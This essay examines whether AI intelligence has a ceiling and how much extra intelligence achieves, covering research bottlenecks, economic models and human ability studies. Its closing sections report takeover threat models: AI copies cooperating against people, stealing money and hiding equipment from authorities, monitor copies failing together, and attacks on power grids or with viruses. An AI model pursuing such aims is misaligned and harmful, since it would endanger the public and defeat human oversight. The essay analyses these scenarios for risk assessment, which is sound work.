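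Critics often say that progress "fizzles out" when *r* is below 1, but the formula sets no ceiling on the slow project. Once the project is well under way, its efficiency grows roughly with time to the power of 2.3. In practice, though, a very slow process can have much the same effect as a ceiling, because people who had to wait 411 years for a millionfold gain would have little reason to care about later gains.

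The fast project can't keep *r* at 1.5 forever. If it did, the formula would give infinitely many doublings within 22 months, and the twentieth would take less than two days. Physical limits would eventually bring *r* below 1, even if there is as much room for better software as Forethought estimates.

Before that, the time each round of improvement takes could slow the process. Ord calls this the generation time, and shows that growth can't become infinite by any fixed date unless the generation time shrinks toward zero. He thinks that is very unlikely, since designing and training a new model will always take some minimum time.

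A minimum generation time does not rule out very fast growth, however. If every generation took three months and the gains were twofold, fourfold, eightfold and so on, efficiency after two years would be about 69 billion times the starting level. Ord thinks it more plausible that progress would accelerate until generations couldn't get any shorter, continue at a high but steady rate, and finally level off. Where it levels off may depend on the method. The best possible neural network, for example, could be far less capable than the best possible mind on the same hardware.

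Software efficiency may also be the wrong thing to measure. Tom Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI gets good at what it can practice, and that most real tasks provide far less practice material than programming. A model can read plenty of advice about negotiation but may never see a full record of a negotiation and its outcome. An AI that improved itself inside a data center might therefore become superhuman at programming and AI research but remain mediocre at running a company.

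Reed also doubts that simulations can fill the gap, because AI researchers may not be able to tell whether a simulated skill works in the real world. He notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the programs that pass one automatic coding test. This is a good reason to doubt that AI's capabilities in every field would improve together. But records of past events can provide feedback outside programming, as AI's progress in forecasting shows. Reed expects superintelligence to remain possible, with much of the necessary practice coming from the slow work of using AI throughout the economy.

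## What more intelligence achieves in the world

Even an AI with no ceiling on its ability would face slow experiments, scarce equipment and human laws. These obstacles reduce how much its intelligence improves real outcomes. Economists and AI researchers disagree about how large the reduction is.

### Amodei's limiting factors

In economics, the marginal return to labor or capital is the extra output from one more unit of either. This return depends on what else is available. For example, an air force with no spare planes gains little from hiring more pilots. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay, Dario Amodei proposed treating intelligence the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a task, and how soon. He listed five things that can hold back even a very intelligent system.

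| Limiting factor | One of Amodei's examples |
|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace, so experiments on them take time |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them |
| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead |
| Constraints from humans | Laws require clinical trials, and people are slow to change their habits |
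| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light |

Amodei described an AI he called a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". It would run as millions of copies, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He did not expect it to transform the world within days, because building hardware and running experiments take time. But he found it equally implausible that it would add very little.

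His main reason was that intelligence can find ways round many of these obstacles, given time. Suppose a drug project needs ten experiments in a row, each lasting six months, with three months of thinking after each one. Even instant thinking would only cut the project from seven and a half years to five. But if a better researcher who thought instantly could learn as much from four well-chosen experiments, the project would take two years.

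Better drugs could also shorten clinical trials. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge trials to detect any benefit. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works five times as well needs about a twenty-fifth as many. Regulators also move faster when a benefit is obvious, as when they approved the mRNA COVID vaccines in nine months.

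Amodei guessed that powerful AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He thinks that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of the field's progress, and that more talent could make these discoveries at least ten times as frequent. A small number of researchers make them, often several each, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could also have come earlier. For example, biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes.

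The CRISPR example is good evidence that some discoveries are delayed by the lack of an idea, not the lack of an experiment. It is less clear how many more such discoveries remain, because overlooked facts are easier to recognize as important after someone has used them. Repeated success is also ambiguous evidence, since a researcher who makes one big discovery gets more money, staff and attention for the next. Amodei was very skeptical that AI could fit a century of progress into a single year, because some experiments have to follow others. For the same reason, he thought AI systems improving their successors would have a smaller effect on the world than people might imagine.

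### A model in which the returns level off

*(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025), a Brookings Institution working paper, turns the idea of limiting factors into an economic model. It divides production into a physical part and an intelligent part. Arms, excavators and factories do the physical work, and intelligence makes them do it well. For example, a chef needs a recipe, but even the best recipe needs a cook and can't make dinner a hundred times more enjoyable.

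One simple version of their formula is

*Y* = 2*PI* / (*P* + *I*),

where *Y* is output, *P* is physical capability and *I* is intelligence. If *P* and *I* are both 1, output is 1. Raising *I* to 10 lifts output to 20/11, or about 1.8. Raising it to 100 lifts output only to 1.98, and no amount of intelligence takes it past 2. At that point, people are already using their equipment as well as anyone could.

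Output here has a ceiling of 2*P*, even if intelligence grows without limit. That ceiling rises with physical capability, and a more intelligent system could presumably design better robots and factories. Suppose every hundredfold increase in intelligence eventually allows a tenfold increase in physical capability, so that *P* is the square root of *I*. Output then has no ceiling, though the returns to intelligence still diminish.

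The result also depends on whether intelligence can replace physical capability. Kording and Marinescu's general formula has a parameter for this, and at some values output grows without limit as *I* increases, even if *P* never changes. One example is *Y* = ((√*P* + √*I*)/2)², shown in the last column of the table.

| Intelligence | Output if *P* stays at 1 | Output if *P* grows as √*I* | Output if intelligence can replace *P* |
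|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 18 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 198 | 2,550 |

Kording and Marinescu think the disagreement between economists and AI experts comes down to this setting. For their main case they borrow a value from research on how easily manufacturers replace workers with machines. This is a reasonable starting point, but replacing a factory worker with a machine is not the same as replacing a machine with a cleverer plan. Some replacement of the second kind clearly happens, as when a video call replaces a flight or a better design uses less steel, but nobody has measured how far it could go.

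Their argument about timing is stronger. The price of AI for a given task has been halving about every six months, which makes it about a thousand times lower after five years, while the price of the average industrial robot took thirty years to fall from over $100,000 to about $20,000. The total capital used by American businesses grew by 3.4% a year between 1987 and 2024, so it doubled in about 20 years. If *P* kept growing at that rate and intelligence were unlimited, output would reach about 3.9 after 20 years. If AI raised the growth of *P* to 20% a year, output would reach about 77. Output over a few years depends mostly on the amount of equipment, but over a few decades it depends on how much AI can speed up building more.

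Kording and Marinescu also point to the computer revolution. Computing power grew enormously, but information technology added at most about one percentage point a year to economic growth, even at its peak in the 1990s and 2000s. This is decent evidence that huge gains in one input can have modest effects, but weaker evidence about AI, because the computers of the 1990s could do only a small share of the mental work that people did.

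### How much of research AI would have to do

In Jones's model of research, slow tasks hold back the whole, as scarce equipment does in the formula above, so the share of tasks that AI can do is central. He asked what it would take to make research ten times as fast, a change about as large as the Industrial Revolution brought to economic growth. With his usual assumptions, AI would have to take over about half the research tasks people now do, however good it became at them. If it took over only a quarter, even infinitely productive machines would make research no more than four times as fast.

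Once AI takes over more than half of people's tasks, the quality of the machines matters much less. If it takes over 60%, machines have to become about 100 times as productive to reach the tenfold speedup, but if it takes over 80%, they have to become only about 10 times as productive. Productivity here includes speed and cost as well as skill, so progress could be very fast even if there is a ceiling on talent. A system no more talented than a good scientist, but able to do most of a scientist's job quickly and cheaply, could speed up research more than a genius that could do only a third of the job.

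The model also helps explain why AI transformed mathematics in 2026 before it transformed medicine. Nearly all of a mathematician's tasks are mental. Jones expects much smaller gains in drug development and particle physics, where much of the work is experimental.

Jones's figures depend heavily on how strongly tasks hold one another back. His estimate of this comes from a study of research teams that compared people of differing ability, and machines might complement one another differently. He supports the estimate with an example from economics. A computer can invert in a minute a large table of numbers that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced a million times as fast. This shows that other tasks held economists back, though nobody has a good measure of how fast understanding advances.

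Jones adds that the economy has its own bottlenecks, because slowly improving industries limit overall growth more than fast-improving ones raise it. He therefore considers a tenfold speedup less feasible than one of 1.2 or 1.5 times. But even raising productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year would make living standards in 150 years about 50 times today's level instead of about 15 times.

### Whether more able people achieve more

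Some people score much higher than others on tests of reasoning, so comparing what they achieve provides some direct evidence about the returns to intelligence. If these returns leveled off within the human range, that would be a reason to doubt that machines slightly above that range would achieve much more.

Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, compared the pay of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on a compulsory military test. Better-paid men generally scored higher, but above about €60,000 a year, average scores leveled off at one standard deviation above the mean, a level that roughly one man in six exceeds. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. The University of Amsterdam (2023) cautioned in its announcement that the data covered only men, only Sweden and only cognitive skills.

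Finland tests its conscripts in much the same way, but the plateau does not appear there. In a preliminary draft, *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, Terviö (2023) used records of more than 300,000 Finnish men and measured their earnings at the same ages. Average scores rose faster and faster toward the top of the pay scale. Among the top 1% of earners, 29% had the highest possible grade on a nine-point scale. In the Finnish records, too, the highest wages are replaced with a typical top wage, which could have hidden part of the rise. Terviö could not explain why two such similar countries differ.

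Even if the Swedish plateau is real, it doesn't show that extra ability stops helping. Keuschnigg and colleagues measured how able the top earners are, not how much more people earn when they are more able. Suppose a lottery moved a few people of ordinary ability into the top 1%. The average ability score there would fall, even though ability would still raise everyone else's earnings as much as before. Such a plateau may therefore mean that luck and family background determine who reaches the very top.

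In Terviö's data, average earnings rose with ability at every level, and slightly faster near the top. He also cites research in which about 7% of the Finnish men who scored highest on visual puzzles became inventors, compared with less than 1% of those who scored below the median. Researchers who followed 48,558 people in the United States and Britain looked for a point beyond which more ability stopped helping or did harm. They found that the relation between ability and health, education and work was mostly either linear or close to zero.

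Kording and Marinescu cite an older study that seems to point the other way. The psychologist Lewis Terman followed children with IQs above 140. Many of them did well without becoming famous, while two children his team had tested and rejected went on to win Nobel Prizes. But this may only show that a childhood test is a poor way to identify great scientists.

On balance, the evidence from people is against a plateau, at least in the range that tests can measure. We can learn little about machines from it, because no person in these studies could think a hundred times as fast as the others or work as a thousand copies. Pay is also a poor measure of what someone achieves. Richard Trevithick, for example, died in poverty despite having invented the high-pressure steam engine.

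### What AI has changed so far

Scientists have begun to see the bottlenecks that Amodei and Jones described. For *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists for Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The scientists thought AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and they put most of that time back into research. As Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments and data collection. The backlog of untested hypotheses had grown for 41% and shrunk for about 25%.

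Checking AI's output also takes time. Of the scientists who saved time with AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of the time saved on checking. To check a prediction about a protein, for example, someone has to make the protein and test it. Automated laboratories could help, but James Zou, a data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that they can still do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry.

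The survey relied on scientists' estimates of their own savings, and its online panels may have attracted frequent users of AI. But Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found a similar imbalance in the records of 1,819 scientists who used ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages about research.

Better ideas can still speed up discovery when the backlog of untested ones is growing. Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a month, and one in twenty turns out to be right. On average, it makes one discovery every two months. If AI helped it choose better hypotheses, so that one in five was right, it would make two discoveries a month with the same equipment. Worryingly, the scientists whom Codreanu and colleagues surveyed reported a shift toward safer questions, which may be more likely to succeed but less valuable.

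Writing in Noahpinion in July 2026, Noah Smith described even smaller effects outside science. He thought machines had already become smarter than people, yet most people still commuted, sat in front of a computer and collected a paycheck much as before. Productivity growth was decent but not amazing. Among American long-distance truckers, whom many people had expected to lose their jobs to AI first, employment was slightly higher than ten years earlier.

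Many people barely use AI at work, which is a simpler explanation for part of what Smith thought might be due to diminishing returns to intelligence. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, surveyed 38,375 American adults that summer and found that 55% of workers did not use AI even once a month. The 9% who said it saved them eight hours or more a week accounted for over half of all the hours saved. However capable AI is, it can't have shown its full effect when most workers have not taken it up.

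Smith also gives three reasons to expect large gains even if machines never become much smarter than people. One is that companies can manufacture AI. A country can't quickly double its population of engineers, but it can build more data centers and robots by reinvesting part of what it produces. He compares this to finding a way to manufacture more land in any city.

Another reason is that AI could gather knowledge that nobody has written down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that, if one were the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimeter high. No one at Zeiss can fully explain how, because the work depends on many small tricks spread across its employees. An AI that watched a whole factory through sensors could collect such tricks, suggest improvements and help weaker firms catch up. In Kording and Marinescu's model, this counts as a gain in intelligence,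 so the benefit would level off once firms were using their equipment as well as possible. Smith's last reason is that AI may discover and exploit his "cloud laws", regularities too complex for people to grasp.

These predictions are plausible, but he offers little evidence that AI has done any of this on a large scale yet. The Zeiss example also counts partly against his argument. If the employees' skill lies in their hands and senses, the sensors may miss much of it, and a rival would still have to build the machines.

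### Power, authority and trust

Gaining power over people is different from making an economy more productive. Dwarkesh Patel argues that intelligence matters much less for power than people who fear superintelligence assume. Games such as Go and Diplomacy give a misleading picture of politics because they reward clever strategy. Highly intelligent people, such as physicists, do not run the world. Patel thinks a president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept the government's authority, not because he can outthink everyone else.

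Patel argues that today's training, which rewards skill at tasks such as programming, doesn't mainly produce a politician's talents, though he doesn't deny that a machine could have them or seek power. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, rather than a single AI to outwit humanity.

One reader replied by asking whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. This is a good reply because a trait can be essential even if the most successful people don't have the most of it. Nearly all professional basketball players are very tall, so height is a poor guide to which of them is best, even though it matters enormously for who gets to play. Similarly, comparing presidents with physicists doesn't help much in predicting what would happen if one side in a conflict could reason far better than the other.

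Another reply, to a copy of Patel's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is that an AI could assemble a large organization without persuading anyone to join, because it could run thousands of nearly identical copies that pursue the same goals. A politician, by contrast, needs authority because large projects need many people, who have different aims and have to trust one another. The reply also suggests that one AI could combine a physicist's grasp of technology with a politician's grasp of people, which humans rarely do.

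But copies solve only part of the problem. People still own the land, run the power stations and command the police, so an AI would need their cooperation until it had enough robots to manage without them. Patel's argument is strong here, because a brilliant system that nobody trusted could do little in the physical world if people kept it away from money, networks and machinery.

But companies are already giving AI systems access to these things because doing so is profitable. An AI may therefore not need cunning to gain authority, because people may delegate it. If automated firms outcompeted all others, as Patel's own forecast suggests they might, machines would control much of the economy even if none of them was a great schemer.

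### Whether a ceiling near human level would make AI safe

If machines could never be much more intelligent than the best people, some catastrophe scenarios would become unlikely. No AI could invent weapons that nobody else could understand, or foresee every countermove. But several writers who worry about AI do not rely on such abilities. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that concerns for civilization begin at the level of "powerful AI" he described in his earlier essay. AI could reach that level even if the ceiling were only slightly above the best human experts.

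Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist and writer on AI risk, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity through sheer numbers if they cooperated against people. He argues that the computing power needed to train the first such system could run several hundred million copies of it for a year. These copies could steal or earn money, recruit human helpers and set up equipment out of reach of the authorities. Few people would feel safe if a hostile nation of that size suddenly appeared, even if its citizens were no smarter than anyone else.

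The number of copies is very uncertain. Joseph Carlsmith estimates that 10^15 operations per second is probably enough to match a brain. A system running at that speed performs about 3 × 10^22 operations in a year, so running 300 million of them for a year would take about 10^31. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and 10^26 operations would run only about 3,000 such systems for a year. But a developer has far more computing power than one training run uses, and current models may need less to do a person's work. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could already run about 20 million AI researchers if its models were good enough.

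Speed would add to the advantage. A million copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed, well below the 10,000-fold speed that physics seems to allow, would do 10 million to 100 million years of human thinking every year.

The most direct objection is that thinking is not enough. In Kording and Marinescu's model, millions of extra minds raise intelligence but not physical capability. Hostile machines, like friendly ones, would therefore have to wait for factories and experiments, and would depend on electricity that people can cut off.

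This objection is weaker when an AI is trying to destroy things rather than build them. When production needs several inputs, an attacker only has to damage one. In the formula above, with both inputs at 1, unlimited intelligence can at most double output, but destroying two thirds of the physical capability halves output, and destroying all of that capability stops production. Real economies have reserves and can repair damage, so the formula exaggerates their fragility. Still, an attack on a power grid or with a deadly virus takes far less equipment than an industrial revolution. Amodei's human constraints also protect us less in this case, because a hostile AI would be willing to break the law or run a trial without consent.

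Karnofsky's argument also depends on the copies acting together, which they might not do. Copies given different jobs could develop different aims, and developers could use some AI systems to watch others. Yet copies of one model share the same training, so if one has a dangerous flaw, the rest probably have it too. A copy used to watch the others might therefore fail just when people need it. Whether many AIs would cooperate against people depends on their goals, not on whether intelligence has a ceiling.

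Yudkowsky and Soares make a related argument from history on their website If Anyone Builds It. They write that groups have often dominated others through fairly small advantages in science, technology and planning, and give the Spanish conquistadors as an example. The conquistadors had the same kind of brain as the people they conquered. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that an AI far better than people in only one or two ways might gain a decisive advantage, and that small advantages can compound very quickly.

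Hernán Cortés's conquest of Mexico is not a clear example of a small advantage being enough. He landed in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later, but tens of thousands of local allies fought beside him, and smallpox killed many of the defenders. Other expeditions failed. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida, and only four survived. A list of successful conquests leaves out such failures, so we can't tell from it how often a small advantage is enough.

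The alliances are relevant to Patel's argument, though, because Cortés had no authority in Mexico when he arrived and gained a great deal of it by exploiting hostility between the Aztecs and their neighbors. An AI could similarly offer to help one company or country against its rivals, and it wouldn't need everyone's trust if enough people wanted that help.

But a compounding advantage grows quickly only where the outside world allows each round to be short. An advantage that grows by 1% each round doubles in about 70 rounds. If a round takes a day, as it might in software or trading, that is ten weeks. If it takes a year, as it might when each round requires a new factory, rivals have 70 years to copy the idea or respond.

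A low ceiling would still help defenders. Experts could understand and check what an AI proposed, and defensive systems could be roughly as capable as any attacker. The danger would depend much more on how many copies of an AI were running, how fast they worked and what equipment they controlled. Governments can limit those things without knowing how to measure intelligence, since data centers, power supplies and factories are hard to hide.
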